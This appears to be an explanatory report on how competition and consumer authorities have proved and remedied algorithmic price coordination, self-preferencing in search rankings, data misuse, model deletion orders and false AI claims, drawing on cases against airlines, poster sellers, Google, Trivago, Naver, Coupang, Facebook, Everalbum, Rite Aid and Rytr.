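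Footnotes allowed airlines to bargain across routes. Each fare could carry a code pointing to a note about its conditions, including the last date of sale. Suppose a competitor sells a $150 fare on a route where your airline makes most of its money. You file an equally low fare on a route that matters to the competitor, and give the two fares matching footnote codes and the same last ticket date. The competitor can work out that your discount will end when its own does. If it withdraws the $150 fare, you withdraw yours. No phone call or meeting has taken place, so a search of the airlines' offices would find no minutes.

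United and USAir settled first, and the court entered a judgment against them on 1 November 1993. ATP and the other six airlines agreed to similar terms in March 1994. According to the notice in the Federal Register (1994), the settlement stopped ATP from circulating first ticket dates and restricted how it could circulate footnotes and similar tags. It also barred the airlines from using the system to spread information about fare changes they were only considering.

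The settlement left the database running, and airlines could still see and match each other's current fares. An airline could also propose an increase by actually raising a fare, waiting to see who followed and cancelling the increase if nobody did, but it now risked losing sales in the meantime. Because the case never went to trial, no court decided whether a series of filings and counter-filings amounts to an agreement.

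### Posters on Amazon

The next cases were much easier to prove. By the 2010s many sellers on Amazon used repricing software, which collects competitors' prices and applies a rule the seller has chosen. A common rule is to charge a penny less than the cheapest competitor. If two sellers of the same poster use that rule, they undercut each other until one reaches its minimum price.

By March 2011, Trod and GB eye, two British sellers of pop and sports posters, had agreed to stop undercutting each other on Amazon's UK site, except when a third seller was cheaper than both. GB eye was also a wholesaler that supplied Trod, and Trod had complained that its supplier was undercutting it, according to Travers Smith's *Price-fixing*. The two companies made the agreement by phone and email, as Cooley (2017) describes, and then each set up its own repricing software to follow it.

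The arrangement lasted until at least July 2015, and the prices were public throughout. Outside testing could have shown that the two sellers' prices matched, but could hardly have shown that they had agreed to match them. GB eye reported the cartel to the CMA in return for immunity, and the investigation took eight months. In August 2016 the CMA fined Trod £163,371. That December Trod's managing director, Daniel Aston, accepted a five-year ban on running any UK company. Fieldfisher notes that this was the first time the CMA had used its power to disqualify directors over competition law.

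American prosecutors also pursued poster sellers. In *United States v. Topkins* (2015), the Justice Department charged David Topkins, an executive at an online seller, with fixing poster prices on Amazon's American marketplace between September 2013 and January 2014. Topkins and other sellers agreed on prices, then adopted specific pricing algorithms and wrote code to keep their prices in line with the agreement. He agreed to plead guilty, pay a $20,000 fine and cooperate. It was the Antitrust Division's first criminal case aimed specifically at e-commerce. That August, a grand jury indicted Trod for conduct during the same months, and PYMNTS later reported that Trod had pleaded guilty.

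### A message in a shared booking system

The EU's highest court considered a case in which nobody had found emails between the competitors. Eturas ran an online booking system that many Lithuanian travel agencies used to sell package holidays. In August 2009 it asked some of them what discount they wanted the system to apply, as Steptoe recounts. It then told the agencies through the system that it would cap online discounts at 3%, and changed the software to do so. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but they had to take extra technical steps.

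In June 2012 Lithuania's competition authority fined the 30 agencies more than €1.5 million. The authority argued that each agency had seen the message, knew the others had received it too, and went along with the cap. It had no evidence that the agencies had discussed the cap with one another, as Cooley's *European Court Provides Guidance on Application of Antitrust Rules to IT Platforms* (2016) points out.

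The court ruled in January 2016 that an agency that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice, which is looser than an agreement. Simmons & Simmons' *ECJ rules that an automatic fee discount cap could amount to a concerted practice* (2016) explains that the agency could rebut this presumption by objecting, distancing itself, or showing that it had not kept to the cap. But an authority could not assume that an agency had read a message just because the system had sent it. Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court then had to apply this test to the facts, which Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2017) suggests may have been the harder task.

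By the end of 2016 enforcers had good reason to think they knew how to handle pricing software. People had agreed on prices and used software to carry out the agreement, so agencies had to prove the agreement, which took messages more than code. Bill Baer, who headed the Antitrust Division, said in the Justice Department's announcement of the Topkins case that the division would not tolerate such conduct "whether it occurs in a smoke-filled room or over the Internet". Agencies won these cases without any change to the Sherman Act or its European equivalents.

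The poster cases are weaker support for that view than they seem, because agencies were most likely to find cases like these. The sellers had put their plans in writing, and in Britain one of them had reported itself. The airline fare case was a better warning, because the airlines had communicated through the pricing system itself, and the government settled without learning whether a court would have called that an agreement. Software that raised prices without any agreement would leave even less evidence.

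The Board did not have to prove an agreement to regulate the reservation screens. Modi (2026), in *Reaching Colluding Altitude*, argues that the Department of Transportation should now use the same power over unfair competition against airlines' pricing software, because automated data exchanges make an agreement so hard to prove. The Department is the natural agency to do this because Congress exempted airlines from the FTC's version of the power.

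## Proving what a ranking algorithm did, 2010 to 2026

Under the airline display rules, officials could act against a biased ranking without showing how many sales a rival had lost. No such rule covered web search, so when websites complained that Google ranked its own services above theirs (self-preferencing), agencies had to show what the ranking did and why that broke a general law.

### Google in Washington and Brussels

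Google's price comparison service, which collects offers from online shops, began as Froogle and became Google Product Search in 2008 and Google Shopping in 2013, according to TechPowerUp's *European Commission Fines Google in €2.42 billion for Antitrust Violations*. Independent comparison sites competed with it but depended on Google's search engine for many of their visitors.

From 2008 Google showed its own service's offers in a box with pictures and prices, usually at or near the top of the results page. Its ranking rules lowered sites with little original content, which heavily affected comparison sites because they consist mostly of other companies' product listings. Like Apollo's ranking by departure time, the rules named no competitor, but Google did not apply them to its own box.

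The FTC began investigating Google in 2011, and in January 2013 all five commissioners agreed to close the search part of the inquiry without bringing a case. They accepted that some of the changes may have hurt individual competitors, but concluded that Google could plausibly justify them as improvements to its search engine. Staff had collected more than nine million pages of documents, and click data suggested that users benefited from the box.

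Two years later the FTC accidentally released part of an internal staff report to *The Wall Street Journal*. The staff had recommended suing Google over several practices, but not over search bias. They described how Google had tested demoting comparison sites with its raters, people it pays to judge search results. The raters disliked a broad version, so Google adopted a narrower one. Either side could have used this test as evidence, because the raters evidently valued the sites Google was demoting, but Google changed its plan when they objected.

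The European Commission examined the same conduct and reached the opposite result, but took much longer. Foundem, a British comparison site, complained in November 2009, and the Commission opened a formal investigation a year later, according to King & Wood Mallesons. The Commission first tried to settle, but Google's last offer failed in February 2014, as Simmons & Simmons (2017) recounts. It then sent formal charges in April 2015 and July 2016. On 27 June 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion for abusing its dominance in search, EUbusiness' *Antitrust* (2017) reports.

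The European Commission's case against Google over shopping search rested more on search results and traffic than on Google's code. The Commission analysed about 1.7 billion search queries, or 5.2 terabytes of data. It found that even the highest-ranked rivals appeared on average only on page four, while 90% of clicks went to page one, according to DW's *EU slaps Google with record fine*. It also used competitors' traffic data and surveys on the effect of visibility, according to IBTimes UK's *Google hit with record $2.7 billion fine over shopping search monopoly*.

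Those figures alone could have an innocent explanation. People may click the first result because it is the best one, and rivals may appear on page four because few users want them. To separate the effect of position from that of quality, someone has to move a result without otherwise changing it. The Commission had such evidence, and said in its announcement that moving the first result to third place cut its clicks by about half.

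The Commission could also link rivals' lost traffic to Google's actions. After demotions, traffic to certain rivals fell suddenly by 85% in Britain and by up to 92% in Germany, and the Commission said nothing else explained the drops. Traffic to Google's service grew 45-fold in Britain over the period of the abuse. The service's popularity probably didn't explain all of that growth, since Google staff wrote in a 2006 internal message that the service, then called Froogle, "simply doesn't work".

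Google argued on appeal that the ranking rules had caused much of its rivals' losses, and that the Commission had not called those rules illegal in themselves. The EU courts held that the abuse was the combination of moving rivals down under those rules and exempting Google's own box from them. The lower court upheld the fine in 2021 but rejected a separate finding about effects on general search. The EU's highest court dismissed Google's last appeal on 10 September 2024.

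That court relied on the circumstances of this market, in which Google sent comparison sites a large share of their visitors, users concentrated on the first few results, and the sites had no effective way to replace lost traffic. It did not forbid every dominant company to favour its own products. The Commission did not have to prove that Google meant to harm anyone.

The FTC and the European Commission disagreed less about what Google's ranking did than about what the law required. The FTC used click data to assess whether users liked the new page, while the Commission used it to find out where competitors' visitors had gone. An American court might have accepted Google's justification even if it had seen all the Commission's data.

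The Commission gave Google 90 days to start treating rivals and its own service equally, with further fines of up to 5% of its parent company's average daily turnover if it did not, but left Google to work out how. Google turned its comparison service into a separate unit that bids against other comparison sites for places in the box, and many rivals objected that they now had to pay to be seen. The final ruling came almost fifteen years after Foundem's complaint and concerned a page that Google had replaced seven years earlier.

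### Trivago's top offers

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) faced an easier legal question. Trivago compares the prices that booking sites charge for the same hotel room, and it advertised on television that it would help people find a cheap rate. For each hotel, it showed one offer in large green type and made the others less prominent. The booking sites paid Trivago a fee whenever a user clicked on their offers. The ACCC sued in August 2018, alleging that Trivago had misled users because these fees influenced which offer appeared in green.

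The code did matter in the Trivago case. The ACCC's data specialists help its investigators read source code and other documents about algorithms, and the G7's *Compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets* (2021) gives the case as an example of such analysis. The code could show that the fee entered the calculation, but Trivago's data were needed to show how much difference it made. In about two-thirds of listings, a more expensive offer had taken the top position over a cheaper one.

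In the ACCC's case against Trivago, both sides called experts on the algorithm. In January 2020 the Federal Court of Australia found that the size of the fee booking sites paid was a very significant factor in choosing the top offer. The exact weight made little legal difference because Trivago had told users it would help them find cheap rates, so the ACCC only had to show that payments often pushed a cheaper rate out of the top position. It did not have to define a market, prove that Trivago dominated it or count the customers that other companies had lost.

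Trivago lost an appeal that November. The ACCC then asked the court for a penalty of at least A$90 million, while Trivago suggested no more than A$15 million. In April 2022 the judge ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million. Trivago had admitted earning about A$58 million in fees from clicks on offers that were not the cheapest, which had led travellers to overpay booking sites by about A$38 million. The penalty was smaller than those fees, but Trivago would have earned something from the same users if it had shown them cheaper offers.

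### Naver

Naver runs South Korea's largest search engine, a price comparison service called Naver Shopping, and a marketplace for independent sellers, now called Smart Store. Naver Shopping lists Smart Store goods alongside those from competing marketplaces. In October 2020 the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) announced that Naver had repeatedly changed the ranking to favour Smart Store. The KFTC ordered Naver to stop and fined it about 26.5 billion won, a figure the commission later put at 26.6 billion.

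One alleged change concerned a rule meant to stop a single shop from filling the page. According to the Korea Fair Trade Commission's *NAVER Shopping Press Conference Transcript* (2020), Naver treated each competing marketplace as one shop but counted every Smart Store seller as a separate shop. Suppose the rule favoured pages with at most two listings from any shop. A competing marketplace's 500 sellers would then share two good places, while 500 Smart Store sellers could each compete for two. The rule involves neither price nor quality, and it can seem fair to someone who doesn't know how Naver counts shops.

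The KFTC also had evidence of Naver's motives. Naver had capped Smart Store goods when it seemed they might dominate the results. Shortly before its payment system, Naver Pay, launched in 2015, the executive in charge of it asked for a looser cap and got it. According to The Korea Times' *Naver fined W26.7 bil. for manipulating search algorithm* (2020), the KFTC cited employees' emails to show that Naver expected wider exposure to increase use of Naver Pay. The KFTC also alleged that Naver had guaranteed Smart Store a fifth of the products on each page.

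Naver replied that it had revised the shopping algorithm more than 50 times to keep results varied and give small businesses a chance, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Responds to Fair Trade Commission Fine*. The Seoul High Court nevertheless upheld the KFTC's whole decision in December 2022. A month later the KFTC issued guidelines on online platforms, and one of their examples of a possible violation closely resembled the Naver case.

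In October 2025, the Supreme Court of Korea overturned the High Court's judgment (case 2023Du32709). It held that no Korean law requires a platform to treat competitors' services as well as its own merely because it is dominant. The KFTC had to show that the changes created a concrete risk of harm to competition among marketplaces, such as higher prices, less variety or fewer strong competitors, and that Naver had intended this. A court may presume intent if an authority proves that the harm happened, but proof of intent does not establish a risk of harm.

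In assessing the effect of the ranking changes, the Supreme Court noted that only a fairly small share of the competing marketplaces' sales came through Naver Shopping, and a larger share came from people who visited them directly. Their sales had kept growing, they had kept their sellers, and strong new marketplaces had entered. Smart Store had grown faster than the existing competitors, but the High Court had not examined whether this was because of the ranking changes, a better service or the growth of online shopping in general.

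On the facts the Supreme Court relied on, rival marketplaces could largely do without Naver's comparison service. This was the main difference from Google, whose rivals depended on its traffic. By contrast, the KFTC's own guidelines, reproduced in the OECD's *Algorithmic competition* (2023), describe a comparison service that rival marketplaces could hardly do without.

On intent, the Supreme Court objected that Naver had changed its algorithm dozens of times and the KFTC had picked out only the five changes that favoured Smart Store. If a company makes 50 changes and each is as likely to raise its own products in the rankings as to lower them, about 25 will raise them by chance, so selecting five of those shows nothing about the company's aims. The Supreme Court added that studying how a change affects the results is a normal part of running a search service. Most of the evidence that Naver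 had measured the effect on Smart Store could therefore equally reflect ordinary engineering.

The objection is weaker when a company's own documents explain the changes, because random variation does not account for an executive asking for a looser cap to help another product. Still, an agency that collects the full history of changes, with the test results for each, can answer the charge of selection better than an agency with five examples. Reading the source code would have settled neither issue, because code shows how a rule counts sellers but not why a manager wanted the rule or how a rival's customers found the rival's site.

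The KFTC had also argued that Naver deceived shoppers, who assume that higher-ranked products suit them better. The Supreme Court rejected this too. Naver had told users which factors went into its ranking, and it let them sort by price, date or number of reviews instead. The court held that a company may build its own commercial judgement into a ranking without announcing it, as long as the ranking does not deceive people or damage fair competition.

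Kim & Chang, the law firm that represented Naver, calls the judgment a landmark for the legality of self-preferencing. A KFTC director reportedly called it a step backwards. Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* argues that the KFTC had copied the theory of the Google case into a market where it did not fit, but that the judgment does not leave platforms free to do as they like. The latter seems the better reading of the judgment, since the judges left open the possibility that evidence of a real effect could win such a case. They sent this one back to the Seoul High Court, which resumed it on 30 April 2026 (Lee 2026, *Naver self-preferencing case resumes in South Korea after Supreme Court remand*), almost six years after the conduct at issue ended.

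A smaller case concerned Naver's video search. From August 2017 to August 2019, Naver's algorithm gave extra points to videos in one section of its own service, Naver TV. The KFTC treated this as deception and fined Naver a further 200 million won. The High Court upheld that part of the KFTC's decision, reasoning that a higher position alone was enough to make viewers think a video markedly better, but the case later failed for lack of evidence about viewers.

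The Supreme Court of Korea rejected that reasoning in November 2025 (case 2023Du38219). Naver had argued that people choose videos by title, thumbnail and content more than by position. The KFTC had shown that the rankings changed, but not that Naver's videos gained markedly more views relative to videos as a whole, or that viewers misjudged them. The judges declined to rely on the European decision against Google because the market, the users and the law differed. They also noted that Naver gave the points only to videos that had passed an extra internal review, which could be a reasonable way to promote quality.

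The KFTC seems to have adopted the Commission's conclusion without repeating the Commission's measurements. Position matters a lot to someone looking for a shop on a page of text links, but it may matter less to someone choosing among pictures. To test this, the KFTC could have demanded Naver's viewing records and compared views before and after August 2017. It could also have asked whether Naver had made that comparison itself.

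### Kakao Mobility and Coupang

Kakao Mobility runs South Korea's leading taxi app, which serves both ordinary taxis and those in its own franchise, Kakao T Blue. Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025) describes the KFTC's allegation that the company secretly adjusted the app to send passengers to franchise taxis first and leave less profitable rides of under a kilometre to the others. Drivers could not see the ranking, because each driver sees only the rides the app offers and cannot tell who else could have had them. In February 2023 the KFTC ordered the company to change its conduct and announced a fine of 25.7 billion won, later 27.1 billion.

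*Kakao Mobility defeats self-preferencing allegations in appellate court ruling* (Lee, 2025) reports that the Seoul High Court cancelled the fine and the orders on 22 May 2025. The court found it difficult to conclude that Kakao Mobility had discriminated unlawfully. The KFTC appealed, according to MLex's *Kakao Mobility faces South Korea Supreme Court appeal over self-preferencing ruling*. The Supreme Court's judgment on Naver has probably made that appeal harder to win, since the KFTC had argued in both cases that dominance in one market spilled over into another.

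Coupang is a large online retailer that sells its own goods alongside those of independent sellers. In June 2024 the KFTC alleged that Coupang had manipulated its search ranking to favour its own-brand products and had got employees to write reviews of them. The KFTC announced a fine of 140 billion won and referred the company to prosecutors, according to Kwon, Seok and Yeom in *Coupang fined 140 billion won for manipulating search results for private brands*. The final fine was 162.8 billion won. Coupang responded that the decision could end its free next-day delivery and 22 trillion won of planned investment, according to Daum's *Coupang hit with $102 million fine from FTC over search results manipulation*.

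The KFTC and the prosecutors relied on the ban on deceiving customers, which does not require proof that a company dominates its market. Prosecutors indicted Coupang on 1 May 2025, before either Naver judgment. Wolters Kluwer warns that criminal liability for ranking decisions, without fraud or some other separate wrong, could discourage ordinary competition. The alleged staff reviews are closer to such a wrong than the ranking is, because shoppers know that a shop promotes its own goods but assume that customers write the reviews.

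The appeal was still going in June 2026, when Coupang and the KFTC argued about whether an online ranking should reflect the platform's business judgement or a product's objective quality (Lee (2026), in *Coupang, KFTC clash over ranking algorithms in latest appeal hearing*). The Naver judgments allow a platform to use its own judgement, but they do not settle how far it may go when the evidence of a product's quality, such as its reviews, comes from the platform's own staff.

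## FTC orders on data misuse, model deletion and false AI claims, 2011 to 2026

In the ranking cases, authorities spent years proving what an algorithm had done. The FTC has largely avoided that work in its personal data cases because companies almost always settle. Its difficulties start after the settlement, when it has to find out whether the company is keeping its promises. Facebook (now Meta) signed the best-known of these settlements, a consent order that it later broke, according to the FTC.

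### Facebook's first order

In 2011 the FTC charged Facebook with deceiving users about their privacy. It alleged that Facebook had made public some information that users had marked as private, such as their lists of friends, and had shared personal information with advertisers after promising not to. It also alleged that Facebook had said outside apps could see only the data they needed, when they could read nearly all of a user's personal data.

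The settlement became final in 2012. Facebook had to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices and get users' express consent before overriding their settings. It also had to run a privacy programme and have an outside firm assess it every two years for twenty years. When a member of the public called for a fine as well, the FTC (2012) replied that it could seek one only if Facebook broke the order.

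Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) as its independent reviewer, which the FTC calls an assessor. Meanwhile, the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica was obtaining Facebook data through a personality quiz. When someone took the quiz, the app could collect data about that person and their friends, including friends who had set their profiles to be visible only to friends. According to *FOIA Cases*, a page by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, this went on from 2014 to 2016 and affected as many as 87 million people.

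PwC's report on the two years to February 2017 nevertheless concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to a redacted copy that EPIC (2018) obtained. Journalists exposed the data collection in March 2018, and the FTC confirmed an investigation that month. By then, the FTC had not charged Facebook with violating the order, despite numerous complaints, according to EPIC's *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order*.

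### Why the reviewer missed it

PwC was testing a programme that Facebook had designed. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) said the programme consisted of nine general claims about how it protected privacy, called assertions, and 61 more specific procedures, called controls, that supported them. A reviewer who checks that each control works as described can easily miss a harmful practice that no control covers. A congressional staffer quoted in MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* said that reviewers checked whether new employees attended a training session, not whether they followed the rules afterwards.

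PwC also treated Facebook as its client. In June 2015 FTC staff asked how far the latest assessment had covered companies that Facebook had bought. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, to pass on to the FTC, because the agency had sent the question to "our client". It said it had left out the companies that Facebook ran independently, since the order covered only Facebook. Chopra (2019) objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* that outside monitors often lack independence from the firms that pay them.

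It is unclear whether Facebook told PwC about Cambridge Analytica. But Facebook's platform routinely let apps read the data of a user's friends at the time, and the FTC's 2011 complaint was partly about how much apps could see. A reviewer who started from that complaint and compared users' settings with what an app could collect would have had a good chance of finding the problem.

A similar failure occurred under Google's consent order. PwC reviewed Google too, and gave it a clean report in 2012. The FTC sued Google that year for breaking the order, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had bypassed privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. David Vladeck, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau when it negotiated both orders, told MLex that with hindsight "we probably would write them differently".

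### The $5 billion settlement

In July 2019 the government accused Facebook of breaking the 2012 order by misleading users about how much control they had over their data, misleading them about what outsiders could see, and failing to maintain a reasonable privacy programme, according to the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order*. Facebook had announced in 2014 that apps would lose access to friends' data, but it let existing developers, including the one who supplied Cambridge Analytica, keep that access for at least another year. Internal documents indicated that Facebook let apps collect excessive data if they spent enough on its advertising, and cut off apps that spent less.

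Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, or about $57 for each of the 87 million people. The law then allowed a penalty of up to $42,530 per violation, so the maximum would have been about $3.7 trillion if each person had counted as one violation. No court would have imposed a penalty close to that, so in practice the amount was whatever the two sides could agree on.

Chopra thought the FTC had accepted too little. The majority had published no estimate of what Facebook had gained by breaking the order, and the settlement protected the company's officers and directors from liability. Facebook could still decide how much data to collect, as long as it documented the decision. Chopra also doubted that Facebook had handed over everything the FTC asked for, and said the company had resisted providing documents from the files of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The majority replied that the settlement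 achieved more than the agency could expect to win in court.

Officials learned from the failed assessments. Under the new order, which also lasts twenty years, the reviewer must do its own fact-finding, sampling and testing, and may not rely mainly on what managers say, according to the FTC (2019). The FTC can approve or remove the reviewer, and Facebook may not mislead it. The reviewer reports to a new privacy committee of independent directors. The FTC said this committee would end Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over privacy decisions. Zuckerberg must personally certify compliance and faces penalties if he certifies falsely. Facebook still pays for the reviews, as companies do under most settlements of this kind, including a later one over discrimination in Meta's advertising.

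Some evidence suggests that reviewers can find more when officials and companies expect them to. PwC's 2019 report, written after the scandal, faulted Facebook, including for mismanaging the privacy training that the order required, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. By then, journalists had already publicized where to look for problems. A new reviewer made findings in 2021, and Meta (2024) told the FTC in a later dispute that it had addressed all of them. The findings are blacked out in the public version of Meta's filing, so outsiders cannot judge whether the stricter reviews caught anything serious.

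### Orders to destroy models

The 2012 and 2019 orders did not make Facebook give up what it had built with users' data. A machine learning model keeps what it learned in training even if the company deletes the training data, so an order to delete only the data can leave the company with most of the benefit. Chopra made this point in 2019, when a settlement over YouTube's collection of children's data let Google keep an algorithm that the data had improved. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces how the FTC then began ordering companies to destroy models.

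The FTC issued its first model deletion order in November 2019, against Cambridge Analytica. It found that the quiz app had told users it would not collect identifying information, then collected their Facebook user IDs, which could be used to find their profiles. The firm had to delete the data and any work product, including algorithms, that "originated, in whole or in part" from it. But Cambridge Analytica had announced its closure in May 2018, so few people, if any, were left to carry out the order or confirm compliance, and it mattered mainly as a template for later ones.

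Everalbum, the second company to receive such an order, was still in business. Its photo storage app, Ever, switched on face recognition by default for most users, although the company's website suggested that they had a choice. Everalbum also kept the photos of users who had closed their accounts. It combined users' photos with public datasets to train face recognition software, some of it for business customers. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the 2021 order gave the company 90 days to destroy any model it had developed even partly with this data. In January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, reported that it had done so.

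In 2022 the FTC settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the companies had violated the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act by collecting children's data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. The settlement required them to destroy data from accounts without parental consent, along with models developed from data the app had collected from children. They had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement under penalty of perjury (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information*, 2022).

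The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was different because it concerned how the company used an AI system, not how it collected the data. Rite Aid had bought face recognition software from two vendors to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. When a camera image matched a photo in the company's database, staff received an alert. According to the FTC's December 2023 complaint, Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it, controlled the quality of the photos or tracked false matches. One photo set off alerts in California, Michigan and New York within 24 hours. Staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, and called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her to a photo that Rite Aid's records described as a white woman with blonde hair.

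Rite Aid had to delete the photos and videos, along with any models derived from them. It also had to tell anyone it had shared the images with to do the same, and to keep the FTC informed of those requests. The order's five-year ban on using face recognition probably mattered more. In a Jotwell review, Margot Kaminski describes the legal scholar Christina Lee's argument that deletion often barely affects the wrongdoer, because another company made the model. Rite Aid fits this argument well, since it bought its software and was not in the business of training models.

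### Checking that a model is gone

Paravision's report shows only that the company told the FTC it had destroyed algorithms, though Mintz treats it as proof that FTC orders have led to their destruction. A false statement could bring civil penalties or, where the order requires an oath, a prosecution for perjury, so most companies probably tell the truth. But these threats don't help the agency detect a lie. An engineer can copy a model's files in minutes, and one forgotten backup would preserve it.

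Outside testing cannot settle whether a model was trained on unlawful data either. If a new face recognition model did unusually well on photos of former Ever users, investigators might suspect that it had learned from them, but an ordinary score would not prove that it hadn't. Investigators would do better to inspect storage systems, training logs and an inventory of every model and its training data, like the one Earnest must keep. Without an inventory, the FTC depends on the company to identify the models trained on unlawful data, and the company benefits from finding as few as possible.

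It is harder still to decide whether an order covers models derived from a deleted model. Suppose Everalbum had used its face recognition model to label ten million public photos, then trained a second model on those labels. The second model would have learned from users' photos without processing any of them. Lawyers could argue over whether the company had developed it "in part" using the users' data or had used only public photos. The Cambridge Analytica wording, which covers anything that *originated* in the data, seems to reach further. Wilf-Townsend notes that an old model can help a company train its successors, so the issue also matters commercially. If the company has already trained a replacement this way by the time an order is final, the replacement will retain much of what the company gained from the data.

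Companies such as Meta publish the weights of some models (the numbers that store what a model has learned) so that anyone can download and run them. An FTC order against Meta would generally not bind the people who hold those copies.

The FTC's record suggests that it would hesitate to order the deletion of a model that millions of people use. In 2023 it alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant and used them to train its speech recognition models. The order barred Amazon from using deleted recordings to improve its models but did not require it to destroy any existing model. An order that year against Ring, a camera maker owned by Amazon, did require deletion, except where it was technically infeasible.

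### The case for and against deletion

Supporters say that deletion addresses harms a fine leaves in place. A model trained on private information may reveal it, or infer things about people that they would not want known. Researchers at Google extracted more than 10,000 passages of training data word for word from ChatGPT. A company that has paid a fine can keep using its model, and may treat the fine as a cost of doing business. With deletion, the agency also does not have to put a dollar value on lost privacy, which courts have found very hard to do. Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, wrote that companies thinking of collecting data illegally should learn from the orders that it was "not worth it".

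Wilf-Townsend accepts much of this but objects that, under the FTC's wording, any amount of unlawful data, however small, requires deleting the whole model. He calls this a "no bad bytes" rule. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, or one in every 11 million. If using them, or even a single 500-word blog post, had been illegal, the rule would require OpenAI to destroy GPT-4, even though nearly all of its value came from other data.

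Excessive deletion is a greater worry in private lawsuits. An agency might choose not to seek deletion where it would be excessive, but someone suing for money has a strong incentive to threaten a company's main product. *The New York Times* has already asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI models trained on its articles.

Wilf-Townsend would have courts first estimate how much of a model's value came from the unlawful data, and order the model deleted if most of it did. Otherwise they would consider whether the company knew it was breaking the law, how much harm the model would go on causing, who else depended on it, and whether a milder remedy would work. He compares this to property law, where courts usually let a large building stand if the builder unknowingly put it a few inches over a neighbour's boundary, but make the builder pay. Milder remedies include filtering what the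 model produces and "unlearning", which means altering a trained model to remove particular information. In 2025 he judged that unlearning still removed information imperfectly and could make a model worse.

Kaminski replies in Jotwell that estimating the value of the data could undo one of deletion's main advantages, which is that it requires no valuation. This objection is fair where a model depends moderately on the data, but nobody needs a precise estimate to see that Cambridge Analytica's models depended on Facebook data or that GPT-4 did not depend on Shakespeare's works.

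Lee separates two purposes of model deletion that the FTC has combined. Deleting a model built on unlawful data takes away the profits of wrongdoing, while deleting a model because it causes harm in use is more like a product recall. Regulators can start a recall with a warning or a repair and withdraw the product only if those fail. This makes recall a better approach for systems that many innocent businesses have built on, since deleting such a system would hurt them all. Rite Aid's conduct called for a remedy like a recall, but the deletion clause targeted data.

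By 2025 no court had ruled on the FTC's legal authority to order deletion, because every company that received such an order had settled except Cambridge Analytica, which was defunct.

### When the FTC can obtain money

The FTC is also interested in deletion partly because its power to obtain money is limited. It had no penalties for first violations, so for decades it used section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a court for an injunction, to win refunds for consumers and take away illegal profits. Chopra listed both refunds and the recovery of profits among the agency's options against Facebook in 2019.

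In April 2021 the Supreme Court held unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that section 13(b) authorises orders about future conduct, but not payments for past conduct. The case concerned payday lenders whom a lower court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion. The FTC could therefore no longer ask a court directly for the profits of a company like Everalbum, though it can still obtain refunds by a slower route that usually begins with a case before its own administrative judge.

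The FTC can still order deletion after the ruling because such orders concern the future use of a model and involve no payment, as Wilf-Townsend points out. Kaminski suggests that commissioners may have been building a replacement for the tools they were losing. Most of the deletion orders came after the ruling, which fits her suggestion, but the FTC had ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete its algorithms and announced the Everalbum settlement before it.

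The FTC can still obtain large payments when a company violates an earlier order or a specific statute. In August 2026 TikTok and its parent company agreed to pay $300 million over alleged violations of the children's privacy act and a 2019 consent order, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026). They will pay another $100 million once a court lifts the earlier order against TikTok's predecessor.

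### False claims about AI

The FTC has found it easier to act against companies that make false claims about AI, because it can compare the advertisement with the product. In September 2024 it announced five such cases as Operation AI Comply. DoNotPay had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. Three of the other cases were against businesses that promised buyers easy income from online shops supposedly run with the help of AI.

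The fifth case, against Rytr, differed from the others because the FTC did not accuse the company of exaggerating what its product could do. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a tool that could turn a few words from a user into a detailed customer review with experiences the user had never mentioned. The FTC alleged that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews and that the tool's "likely only use" was to help people deceive shoppers, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. The final order, in December 2024, banned Rytr from offering any service that generated reviews or testimonials.

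Two Republican commissioners dissented from the Rytr order. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, warned that it "threatens to turn honest innovators into lawbreakers", according to Mondaq's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*. He became chairman in 2025. That July, the Trump administration told the FTC in its AI Action Plan to review past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December the two remaining commissioners, Ferguson and Mark Meador, cancelled the Rytr order. They said that the complaint had not met the legal requirements of the FTC Act and that the order unduly burdened innovation, according to Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* (2025). Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* (2025) reports that this was the FTC's first action under the plan.

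The 2025 commissioners had a reasonable point about harm. Subscribers may not have posted every review they generated, so the number generated does not show how many shoppers saw a false one. A general writing assistant can produce fake reviews too, and few people would ban it for that. But it is hard to think of an honest reason for one subscriber to need thousands of customer reviews in a month. The FTC could have narrowed the order instead of dropping it, for example by allowing the tool but limiting how many reviews each subscriber could generate.

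The FTC's order against Rytr was in force for about a year. Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block* (2025) warns that, given the agency's deregulatory approach to AI, "little should be considered safe" among its earlier orders. A company might reasonably conclude that whether a consent order lasts its full twenty years depends on who wins the next election.

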